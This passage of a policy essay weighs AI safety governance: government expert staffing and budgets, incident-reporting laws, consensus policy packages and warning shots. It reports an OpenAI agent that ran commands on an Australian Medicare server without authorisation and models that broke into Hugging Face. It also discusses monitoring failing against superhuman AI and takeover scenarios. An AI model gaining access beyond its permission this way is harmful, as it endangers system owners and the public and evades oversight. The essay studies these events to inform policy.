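The Boeing 737 MAX shows why both are necessary. Boeing gave the aircraft software that could push its nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The company assumed that pilots would recognise the malfunction and correct it within seconds, and the regulator, which had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, accepted this. After a crash in October 2018, the regulator reminded pilots of the correct procedure and let the planes keep flying. A second crash followed in March 2019, and the two killed 346 people. That September, the safety board reported that Boeing had not tested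 how pilots would cope with the other alarms a faulty sensor would set off. An assessor could have asked for that test years earlier. The investigators' finding protected later passengers, but nobody could use such a finding after a failed critical try.

Training everyone to do both jobs would make a team more adaptable, at a price. Take an agency with five assessors and five investigators, and let an assessor who has to investigate get 40% as much done as a trained investigator. In an emergency that needs all ten to investigate, the agency has the equivalent of 5 + 5 × 0.4 = 7 investigators. Ten generalists who do either job at 80% of a specialist's standard would provide 8. But in ordinary times, the specialists do 10 units of work and the generalists only 8. If emergencies take up a tenth of the agency's time, the generalists are the better choice only when a unit of emergency work is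 worth more than 18 units of ordinary work:

0.1 × 1 × *v* > 0.9 × 2.

Someone who thinks we have only one chance to get AI safety right could easily believe that existing staff would adapt to an emergency, provided it came with a warning. Someone who expects a steady run of correctable faults would do better to hire specialists. People are generally adaptable, but a particular employee can do less at short notice than this suggests.

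### Budgets, pay and turnover

The UK's AISI is far better funded than the US's CAISI. DSIT, the British science ministry, gave AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and plans to give it £60 million a year from then until 2029/30. Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP puts CAISI's budget at about $15 million because it also counts part of a loan from a federal technology fund.

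Published comparisons of AISI's and CAISI's funding differ mostly because they start from different budget figures. Winter and Bullock write that AISI has roughly ten times as much funding as CAISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts it at about eight times, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* at almost six. At $1.33 to the pound, AISI's £66 million is about $88 million, which is 8.8 times CAISI's appropriation but 5.9 times the larger figure. Transformer adds that AISI has more than three times as many staff. The funding gap is much wider as a share of each government's budget. IFP calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share that the UK devotes to AISI.

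Several people have proposed larger budgets for CAISI, which the administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, told a hearing that it would eventually need close to $100 million a year, although his bill to give it a permanent legal basis provides $20 million. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes an enlarged centre with high-security computing facilities.

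| Proposal for CAISI | Yearly budget | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte's bill | $20 million | A permanent centre |
| IFP's limited version | $26 million | Basic tests and standards, with little capacity to work with industry or other countries |
| White House request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | Faster testing of leading models, and assessments of Chinese ones |
| IFP's equipped version | $84 million | 184 staff, enough for every task the government's AI Action Plan gives CAISI |
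| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million | The enlarged centre, after set-up costs of $155–275 million |

IFP's $84 million is mostly pay. It starts from $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and estimates that each employee costs about $350,000 once benefits and other expenses are included. It then adds 10% for further overheads, and on top of that 10% for contracts and 8% for computing:

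184 × $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $84 million.

The Institute for Progress now calls this a minimum, because managing a response to automated AI research would probably take far more people.

Adding posts won't help if no good candidates apply. Winter and Bullock write that private-sector pay packages can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude. IFP proposes paying senior researchers above the normal federal cap, which special hiring rules allow, but even a doubled salary would fall far short of the best private offers. Governments therefore have to rely partly on people who want to do the work for its own sake, which makes treating them badly more damaging.

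CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026, the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had realised Burns once worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent institute, became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November, the centre still had no permanent head.

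Turnover among lower-level staff can waste a large part of a budget. In a hypothetical agency, employees stay for two years, need six months to become fully useful, and leave a post empty for another six months when they go. Each post then produces 18 months of full work in every 30, or 60%. Filling vacancies in two months would raise this to 69%; persuading people to stay four years instead would raise it to 78%. At 60%, an agency with 184 posts has the equivalent of about 110 fully useful staff.

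### Borrowing experts and hiring them faster

Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that the government needs to attract talented people for "tours of duty". Short stays suit researchers who don't want to give up a private career, and they bring recent knowledge into government. But an agency that relies on short stays is always training new people, so a core of long-serving staff has to preserve its methods and contacts.

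Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the US government could call on in an emergency. Paying a retainer to fifty reservists would cost much less than employing them. But many would work for the leading developers, whose own emergency teams would need them at the same time, and some would have to investigate their employer. The government would need to settle conflicts of interest, security clearances and access to equipment in advance, then run exercises to test which reservists respond. Unless reservists can start within a day or so, the corps will be more useful for investigating an emergency than for stopping it.

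Secondments are slower to arrange but give people longer to learn the job. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments and some nonprofits. Winter and Bullock would reform it so that agencies could also borrow from AI companies. CAISI could immediately borrow staff under the existing scheme and from other agencies. IFP regards these loans as stopgaps that would not be enough for even its limited version of CAISI.

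Other proposals would get around federal hiring rules. In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists recommends a federally funded research centre, which would work for the government without being part of it. IFP supports a bill to create a foundation that would let companies and charities pay for fellowships at CAISI's parent institute. In the EU, the European AI Office enforces the rules for the most capable models. Winter and Bullock want it to hire faster and to better resist political pressure to give each member state's nationals a proportional share of jobs.

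The Institute for Progress would also place CAISI staff inside AI companies, much as METR's staff already work inside Anthropic. CAISI staff could then learn about major research projects and internal uses of AI before anything reached the public, which is most valuable under the one-try view. The postings would also keep their knowledge up to date, which few training courses could do.

### Dependence on the companies

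Most people who understand leading AI models have worked for a company that builds them, and many will want to again. An official who hopes to return may hesitate to embarrass a future employer. Staff on loan from a developer have an even more obvious conflict of interest. Officials who work every day in a developer's office may also come to share the developer's assumptions.

Governments still have a good reason to hire from the companies. An assessor who has never trained a large model will find it harder to see which of a developer's assumptions are doubtful, and will have to rely more on the developer's explanations. The British government has made hiring researchers from the leading laboratories one of AISI's performance targets. The 737 MAX case also suggests that the greater danger is a company paying its own assessors, as Boeing paid the people who checked its work for the regulator.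 A former employee on a public salary, with no shares in the company, has much less reason to be lenient.

Ordinary rules can reduce the remaining risk of conflicts of interest. An agency can make recruits sell their shares, keep them away from their former employer's models for a year or two, and put people from rival companies on the same team. A long ban on returning to industry would be harder to combine with tours of duty, since few researchers would accept a two-year post followed by two years without work in their field. Excluding everyone with industry experience would remove these conflicts, but it would also remove much of the expertise.

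Some of the proposed funding could create new conflicts of interest. If companies paid for fellowships through a foundation, CAISI might hesitate to offend its donors. The Institute for Progress also wants CAISI to contract directly with developers, for example to subsidise computing for their alignment teams. CAISI would then help pay for safety work and also judge whether it was good enough. It should at least give the two tasks to different managers.

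Staff can depend too much on politicians as well. ABC News reports, citing two former officials, that the administration asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think the connection might bring the centre more attention and money. *Transformer* reports that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June. A right to publish would protect staff against pressure from companies and politicians, because outsiders could see when a decision ignored the evidence.

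### Access and authority

Well-qualified staff may have little effect on what happens. According to *Transformer*, CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington but no legal power to make companies or other agencies listen. When the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, CAISI seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but its findings apparently had little influence on the decision. In the earlier formula for shutdown capacity, such staff raise the chance of a timely warning but not the chance that somebody acts on it.

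Like CAISI, AISI has no regulatory powers, but it has better connections. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to have similar direct access to a cabinet member or senior White House official. This would cost almost nothing, and might make CAISI more useful in an emergency than hiring another dozen engineers would.

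Staff also need access to the models. The agency responsible for defending America's critical infrastructure from hackers still had no access to Claude Mythos weeks after Anthropic released it, according to IFP.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models to research medical spending. The agent failed to get unpublished data from one Australian health body, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened next. The agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password, then read internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patients'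 records.

The prime minister's office heard about this three months later.

| Stage | Days | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach on 19 June to OpenAI's record of it by 12 August | 54 | Better monitoring by OpenAI or the Australian government |
| From OpenAI's record to its email to the government on 10 September | 29 | A legal deadline for reporting |
| From the email to the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 9 | A staffed contact point with instructions on whom to tell |

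OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of old test and training runs. On 1 September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister and did not mention it, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). The company eventually emailed an address where the public reports security flaws. Nobody at Services Australia, which runs the portal, noticed the email for almost 36 hours, even though the agency has a 24-hour security centre.

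The missing reporting line therefore accounts for about 38 of the 92 days. For most of that time, OpenAI knew about a hole in a government server but the people responsible for the server did not, so they couldn't close it before somebody more malicious found it. The other 54 days passed because the breach went undetected, which no reporting deadline would have fixed. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government is also investigating why its own systems missed the breach.

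The delay did little harm this time, but in a real emergency even the nine days within the government could be too long. Keeping one expert on duty at all hours takes about five employees, who would cost $1.75 million a year based on IFP's per-employee estimate. Few other investments would so clearly be worth the money whether or not failures are recoverable.

### Laws on reporting and audits

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that reporting such breaches to governments was voluntary, and that they would welcome a law requiring it. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, the government plans to introduce such a law in 2027, along with a regulator that would test models itself and could impose large penalties. Australia's AI Safety Institute now has A$30 million and a purely advisory role, according to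 IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*.

A duty to report also requires staff to carry it out. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of how Services Australia reported its own serious data breaches to the privacy regulator. In 117 of 165 cases, the agency took at least 50 days to report a breach after learning of it. An AI regulator with too few staff could similarly take too long to read reports that arrived on time.

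Some American states already have reporting laws. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If a 72-hour deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, Australia would have heard by 15 August instead of 10 September. But a deadline matters only for incidents that a law covers. The Institute for Progress believes that neither state's law would have made OpenAI disclose the Hugging Face intrusion, which was more serious than the Medicare breach.

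Two bills in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours and to say whether they involved internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover models that a company uses only internally, including any that show they can greatly speed up AI research without being asked to. This information would be most useful to someone preparing for a critical try, since it could arrive before any damage occurred.

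Employees may know about a danger that their company has not reported. SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but Winter and Bullock point out that it covers only those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. Winter and Bullock support a federal bill that would protect anyone who reports that the public faces a substantial and specific danger, even if the company has broken no law.

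Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Regular audits could catch a company that was ignoring its own safety procedures, and would give auditing firms a reason to train staff before an emergency. However, a developer may train several new models between audits. The firms will also recruit from the same small group of experts as CAISI, AISI and the developers, so until more people have the skills, hiring auditors will leave government teams with fewer experts.

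## Policy packages written to suit opposing forecasts

Mandatory incident reports and independent audits have supporters who disagree about most other AI questions. Since late 2025, several groups have published lists of such measures and recommended them to people with very different expectations. These groups mostly set out to bridge disagreements about how fast AI will improve and whether making it safer must slow innovation. Their lists may therefore not answer a funder who wants investments that keep their value whether or not failures are recoverable, though they could easily be mistaken for an answer.

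### A joint statement by rival forecasters

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay on AI as a normal technology the same month. In July, members of both teams attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who also attended, drafted a list of what they agreed on. The teams revised it until it represented their views, and Asterisk published it in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

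The list has eleven points, about half of them on policy. Both teams want developers to explain publicly why they believe their systems are safe. They also want independent auditors to examine models during training as well as at the end, stronger protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and more technical experts in government. They support alignment research, including interpretability, and oppose giving current AI systems control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They agree that rapid, secret improvement in AI inside one company could be catastrophic.

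Most of this agreement concerns the period before "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. The *AI 2027* authors accept that AI is a normal technology until roughly then. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that it would stop being normal if strong AGI were built and deployed within a decade. They doubt this will happen, because they think strong AGI would take long experience of real-world use to develop and could not come out of a laboratory. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI.

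The condition matters most for safeguards meant to work even on a misaligned model, such as monitoring. Both teams want these safeguards, but Kapoor and Narayanan expect them to keep helping, while the *AI 2027* team expects them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. That is why the *AI 2027* team considers it so important to solve alignment itself. The teams therefore agree about the stage when even Yudkowsky thinks people can experiment safely, and start to disagree at about the point where a critical try becomes possible. Both might fund the same monitoring system today, but the *AI 2027* team would expect it to be useful for only a few years.

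The two teams also disagree about how long AI should be kept from controlling critical systems. *AI 2027* leaves open eventually handing important decisions to AI, once someone has rigorously shown that the systems are aligned or adequately controlled. Kapoor and Narayanan expect controlling AI to remain a human job.

### Preparing to regulate without regulating yet

Winter and Bullock address a different quarrel, between people who want strict AI rules soon and people who fear that rules will stifle innovation. They propose that governments hold off on restrictive rules for now and build the ability to write and enforce good ones later. Their argument rests on four assumptions:

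- AI may, within ten years, change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, or how best to manage its benefits and risks.
- A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will need some government oversight.
- Governments will take years to build the capacity for that oversight.

The last assumption makes the case urgent. If a government needs three years to recruit experts and set up secure testing, but clear evidence of danger comes only one year before the harm, a government that waits for it will be two years late. Winter and Bullock add that institutions are bad at anticipating exponential growth. For more than a decade, the International Energy Agency kept predicting that growth in solar power would level off, while the industry grew by about 25% a year.

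They don't apply the same reasoning to restrictive rules, although those take time too. By their own account, Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. A government could hire every expert it needed and still have no legal power to act on their advice. One of their proposals would partly solve this by having legislators pass a conditional rule in advance, which takes effect only if, for example, a model reaches a certain score on a test of dangerous abilities. But the rule won't take effect if the test misses the danger.

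They are willing to accept a 95% chance of waste, and they claim that the remaining 5% chance of helping would repay the cost a thousand times over. For that to be true, a measure that helped would have to be worth 20,000 times its cost. For CAISI, at $84 million a year, that is about $1.7 trillion, less than 2% of annual world output. To break even, it would have to be worth $1.7 billion if it helped. Neither figure is absurd for a technology on the scale of the industrial revolution.

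However, this argument covers only money. Winter and Bullock treat lost innovation as the one downside governments should worry about, because new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. Someone with the one-try view has good reason to distrust that pattern, since it comes entirely from technologies whose failures humanity survived.

The measures are mostly modest. Companies would publish their safety policies and send the more sensitive information to a federal agency in confidence. An abandoned federal rule of this kind would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Auditors would check whether the policies were adequate and whether companies followed them. Winter and Bullock also want whistleblower protection, secure ways for agencies and allied governments to share information, legal definitions that officials can update, more testing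 of models, better protection of model weights and faster hiring. They want Congress not to override state AI laws until it has decided what should replace them. They leave out wider emergency powers because they fear abuse.

Clark, in *Import AI 456*, agrees with every recommendation but doubts that the powers would stay modest, since a determined government can usually turn a mild power into a forceful one. Clark has a stake in the question as a co-founder of Anthropic, which such powers would cover, but the government's use of export controls against the company in June supports his doubt. Bullock (2026) concedes that people who favour strict rules will find the package too weak, but argues that they should still prefer it to the status quo. This holds for the audits and the hiring, which cost little and would help a government enforce a halt, but less clearly for the advice to put off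 restrictive rules. Someone who expects a critical try within a few years could support nearly all the measures and still reject the strategy.

### The AI employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Its 1,324 signatories (Willison, 2026) included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. The signatories warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, after which AI might improve too fast for people to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

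The signatories were asking only for the option to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why they turned to the government. Everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down together, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals.

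The letter is weak evidence of an employee revolt. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and according to Axios, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces a rough count from the day of publication, when about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Senior people signed at a much higher rate.

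It is also hard to tell whether the signatories think failures are recoverable. They wrote that society may need time to "address emerging risks". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose criticism thezvi quotes, pointed out that this could mean time to deal with models that sometimes escape from tests and hack other companies, which people have so far survived and corrected. He said it could also mean time to avoid building an AI that hides its tracks, copies and improves itself, and eventually displaces humanity. Soares would have asked for the option to stop before automated research accelerated out of control. thezvi preferred that version but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and wise, because many people would not have signed a letter that used the word "stop".

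The Institute for Progress tried to turn the request into policy. It found good evidence that AI is doing a growing share of AI research. For example, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every seven months. But it found only qualitative arguments that full automation would be dangerous and that pacing would be the right response.

It also gave "pacing" a definite meaning. Experts would work out which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff out of that research and into products, safety research or defences for society. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. Fist and colleagues are not sure that even this would do more good than harm, so they recommend only preparations that meet five criteria:

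1. They target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
3. They cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its dangers prove unlikely.
4. They do not systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. They do not create a regulatory system that somebody is likely to misuse.

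The institute counts 23 measures that qualify. Six concern verification, seven would extend the American lead over China, and the other ten cover transparency, government expertise, planning for risks, resilience and diplomacy.

### Two measures against the five criteria

One of the 23 is a system for detecting new diseases early. The Institute for Progress wants the US public health agency to spend $80 million a year adding genetic sequencing to its monitoring of travellers, wastewater and patients. Stronger controls on chips and chipmaking machines are a harder case.

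| Criterion | Disease early-warning system | Stronger chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Targets only dangerous AI development | Passes, since it restricts no AI development | Fails if read strictly, since the same chips also do harmless work |
| Slows existing AI as little as possible | Passes | Slows it in China, but may leave more chips for users elsewhere |
| Worthwhile even if the dangers prove unlikely | Passes, since it also detects natural outbreaks | Disputed |
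| Does not disadvantage the cautious | Passes | Depends on whether American developers use their lead cautiously |
| Unlikely to be misused | Passes | Doubtful, since officials have wide discretion over licences |

If a pandemic costing $10 trillion strikes once in fifty years on average, the expected loss is $200 billion a year, and the early-warning system would pay for itself by preventing only 0.04% of that loss. This doesn't show that the system would help at a critical try, though. It could limit the damage from a terrorist who used AI to design a virus, but a superhuman AI that planned to release a pathogen would know about the monitoring and could plan around it. The criteria don't test for this, because they use irreversibility only to limit what a measure may target.

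The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* says the best objection to chip controls is that keeping Nvidia out of China gives its Chinese rival Huawei a protected market in which to grow and improve its chips. To answer this, the Institute for Progress would also restrict chipmaking machines, so that Huawei could not easily make enough advanced chips even in a protected market. That would be costly for an ally. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the most important of these machines, expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

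Officials' discretion is a problem whether they use it to permit or to restrict. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American AI chips to Chinese buyers, though none had been shipped by then. In June, the same department used its export powers to take two of Anthropic's models offline.

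The fourth criterion is the most important for a critical try. The institute puts the American lead at about eight months and thinks that policy could, at best, stretch it to more than two years. It hopes that companies would spend some of the extra time on safety, but the controls wouldn't require them to. In the earlier example, the risk at a critical try is 40% and each year of preparation halves it. Developers who spent an entire eight-month lead on preparation would cut the risk to about 25%, while those who spent a quarter of a two-year lead on it would cut the risk only to about 28%. thezvi doubts that anyone will often be willing to use a whole lead this way. A funder who wants chip controls for safety should therefore also want a commitment about how developers will spend the time.

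### What agreement between the camps proves

A measure is more likely to pass the no-regret test if people with opposite expectations both think it is worthwhile, especially if they reached that view independently. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that each camp endorses 90% of good measures and 50% of poor ones, and that a new measure has an even chance of being good. Endorsement by both camps raises that chance to 76% if they judge independently, but only to 64% if one camp repeats the other's reasoning. If proposals are worded so vaguely that each camp would endorse 80% of poor ones, two independent endorsements raise the chance to only 56%.

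The joint statement does fairly well on independence, because the workshop participants were looking for disagreements. Vagueness is a bigger problem for some other attempts at consensus. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) proposes two things humanity needs in order to benefit from AI: a way of living with AI that leaves people meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability between rival powers to build it. Hardly anyone would object to these goals, but they are too broad to help a funder decide what to buy.

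Both camps can also be wrong about the same thing. In Asterisk, the two teams agreed that before strong AGI, AI would be unable to work on its own for long periods. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents carried out tens of thousands of actions against Hugging Face over a weekend. The teams also agreed that AI would probably still not be making scientific discoveries independently in early 2029, but by the autumn of 2026, Fist and colleagues were writing that it regularly made impressive breakthroughs in mathematics. These mistakes show that agreement between rival groups is a poor substitute for evidence, but they don't discredit the policy proposals, most of which look more useful if AI is improving faster than expected.

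Agreement also does not show that a measure is the best use of the money. Kokotajlo and Kapoor can both want more audits while each believes that some other project would do far more good. None of these packages compares its measures with what a specialist project would achieve for the same money, so none shows that its measures pass the expected-value test, let alone the dominance test.

### Which measures also suit a disagreement about recoverability

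How fast AI progresses and whether failures are recoverable are separate questions. Christiano thinks a takeover could come within three years and still believes that preparation can make it less likely. Someone else might expect slow progress that ends decades from now in a failure nobody can correct. A measure that suits both fast and slow progress may therefore still work only if failures are recoverable.

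FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026) suggests that it is better to ask of any proposal whether the evidence that would change people's minds is likely to arrive before the harm becomes irreversible. This question distinguishes between the measures fairly well.

| Measure | If failures are recoverable | At a critical try |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | Other developers learn from each failure | Useful if a near miss or a worried employee gives a warning first |
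| Experts in government | They investigate faults and improve the rules | Useful if they can examine the model and officials listen |
| Protection of model weights | Fewer criminals and foreign states obtain dangerous models | Fewer groups can make the attempt, and a shutdown can still reach every copy |
| Alignment research | Products have fewer faults | Very useful if the results carry over to stronger systems |
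| Wider use of AI products | People find faults and build defences | Little help, and dependence on AI makes a halt more expensive |
| More electricity and data centres | The economy grows and defenders get more computing power | The attempt may come sooner |
| Waiting for clear evidence before passing strict rules | Legislators avoid costly mistakes | Dangerous if the evidence comes too late |

The first four measures also apply to a critical try, although reports and experts help there only if there is a warning. The next two come from people who were trying to reconcile safety with growth. Both teams in Asterisk think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because people learn about the technology's weaknesses that way. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to make it easier to build power lines and data centres, so that the US keeps its lead. A supporter of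 a long halt would probably oppose this, even if it is low-regret by the institute's criteria.

### What governments have adopted

The measures with the widest support among researchers have made little progress in Washington. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan complained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that the federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They blamed a system in which too many people can block a decision. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had got through the House Science Committee but none had reached the floor. The FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports and outside audits, was still waiting for a hearing in another committee. According to Lau and colleagues,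 one of its main sponsors is now adding audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

So far the federal government has relied on promises. In September, Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that included internal and external safety audits, but it is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Trump has shown no interest in slowing AI development. When Amodei urged a slowdown that month and several rivals agreed, Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). CAISI's budget is still far below the minimum that the Institute for Progress recommends. The binding rules on reporting and audits come from states such as California,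 New York and Illinois.

Chip controls have gone further, for reasons that have little to do with AI safety. Lau and colleagues trace much of the recent momentum to a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a former executive of a customer suspected of helping to get restricted chips into China. Eastland reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to add three bills to the annual defence package. The bills would restrict sales of advanced chips, require location checks and tighten controls on chipmaking machines. Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century, but it had not yet passed this one.

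The Commerce Department has also restricted Chinese developers' rental of American chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November, that requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides more than a set amount of remote computing power to Chinese companies.

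## How shared investments can favour one view

A government can pay for testing, chip tracking and expert staff without deciding whether AI failures are recoverable, and still end up favouring one answer. This can happen through design choices within each tool, such as when testers first see a model. It can also happen through how companies, officials and researchers respond to the spending, whichever tools the government funds.

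### Waiting for a clear warning

Winter and Bullock propose that governments build capacity now and regulate "if it ever becomes clear" that AI poses an intolerable risk. This plan works only if the danger becomes clear before it is irreversible.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it will. *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nobody knows how capable AI must be before it gets out of control. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains but otherwise very similar, and someone comparing the two could not easily have told which species would walk on the moon. A company might automate all its AI research and pass that level quietly, with no earlier accident to alarm anyone.

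Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to misread an accident if one happens. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that a disaster humanity survives will almost certainly involve an AI much weaker than a superintelligence. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, companies could reply that they had to build better AI quickly to defend against the next pandemic. COVID did not lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak. Yudkowsky and Soares still see a use for preparation, because a warning can help people who have a response ready. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials who already wanted to topple Iraq's government used the attacks to do it. Someone with the one-try view therefore also has reason to build capacity, though they would mainly want it for a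 halt.

People have already interpreted the Hugging Face breach differently. In New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI laws said that the summer's incidents should serve as a warning shot. Adam Thierer, however, told Reason that, by most accounts, someone had directed a system to do something and it had done it. The writer Gwern had predicted this sort of disagreement. In a passage quoted by a reader of *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Gwern calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because nothing terrible has happened yet and a sceptic can treat the incident as a minor bug. In October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) still rated most components of a loss of control as only weakly plausible.

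Several ambiguous warnings can together justify a change of policy. Suppose an official puts the chance of serious danger at 10% and would support a halt at 50%. An incident that is three times as likely if the danger is real should raise the estimate to 25%, and a second such incident, if independent, should raise it to 50%. An official who dismisses each incident separately will still be at 10% after the twentieth. Yudkowsky and Soares expect warnings to be dismissed this way because they think each escape attempt will be only slightly worse than the last and so will not be news. A government could guard against this by keeping a running record and deciding beforehand how many incidents, and of what kind, would change its policy. It would first have to define those incidents, but *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common definition of loss of control, which could make early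 warnings hard to identify.

OpenAI's response to the breach was mixed. It paused parts of its model development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), but released GPT-6 Astra about six weeks after announcing the breach. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had also missed an earlier sign. According to TheZvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, it trained models for months while they had access to a shared message board, and noticed this only after the breach.

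There are reasons for more hope. A 1988 computer worm led to the first computer emergency response team, as GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* recounts. *Preparing for a warning shot* claims only that the chance of a highly visible failure is more than trivial. Such a failure could get politicians to discuss pauses and mandatory oversight that now look infeasible. *Warning shots* suggests that even small incidents may make them act. With most past dangers, politicians could wait for a disaster before acting, but they may act sooner once they realise that a single AI incident could kill everyone. The breach prompted federal and state proposals for shutdown powers, though none is law yet.

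Demanding strong evidence before acting can also prevent anyone from getting it, as *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues. For example, a government that wants proof of danger before it requires companies to report incidents will not receive the reports that might supply the proof. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that waiting for clarity may leave too little time for technical work and for building the capacity to govern AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* adds that next year's AI will always be more useful for alignment research, so there will always be a reason to wait another year. For these reasons, a strategy of building capacity and then waiting favours the many-try view unless it specifies what would end the wait.

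### Safeguards as a reason to continue

The philosophical paper *AI Safety* (2024) illustrates an extreme form of the worry about safeguards with a rock climber who is certain to fall eventually. Chalk helps her climb higher before she falls, so it may turn a fall that would have broken a few bones into one that kills her. Similarly, if an AI system is certain to fail eventually and its failures get worse as it becomes more powerful, a safety measure that postpones the first failure does harm.

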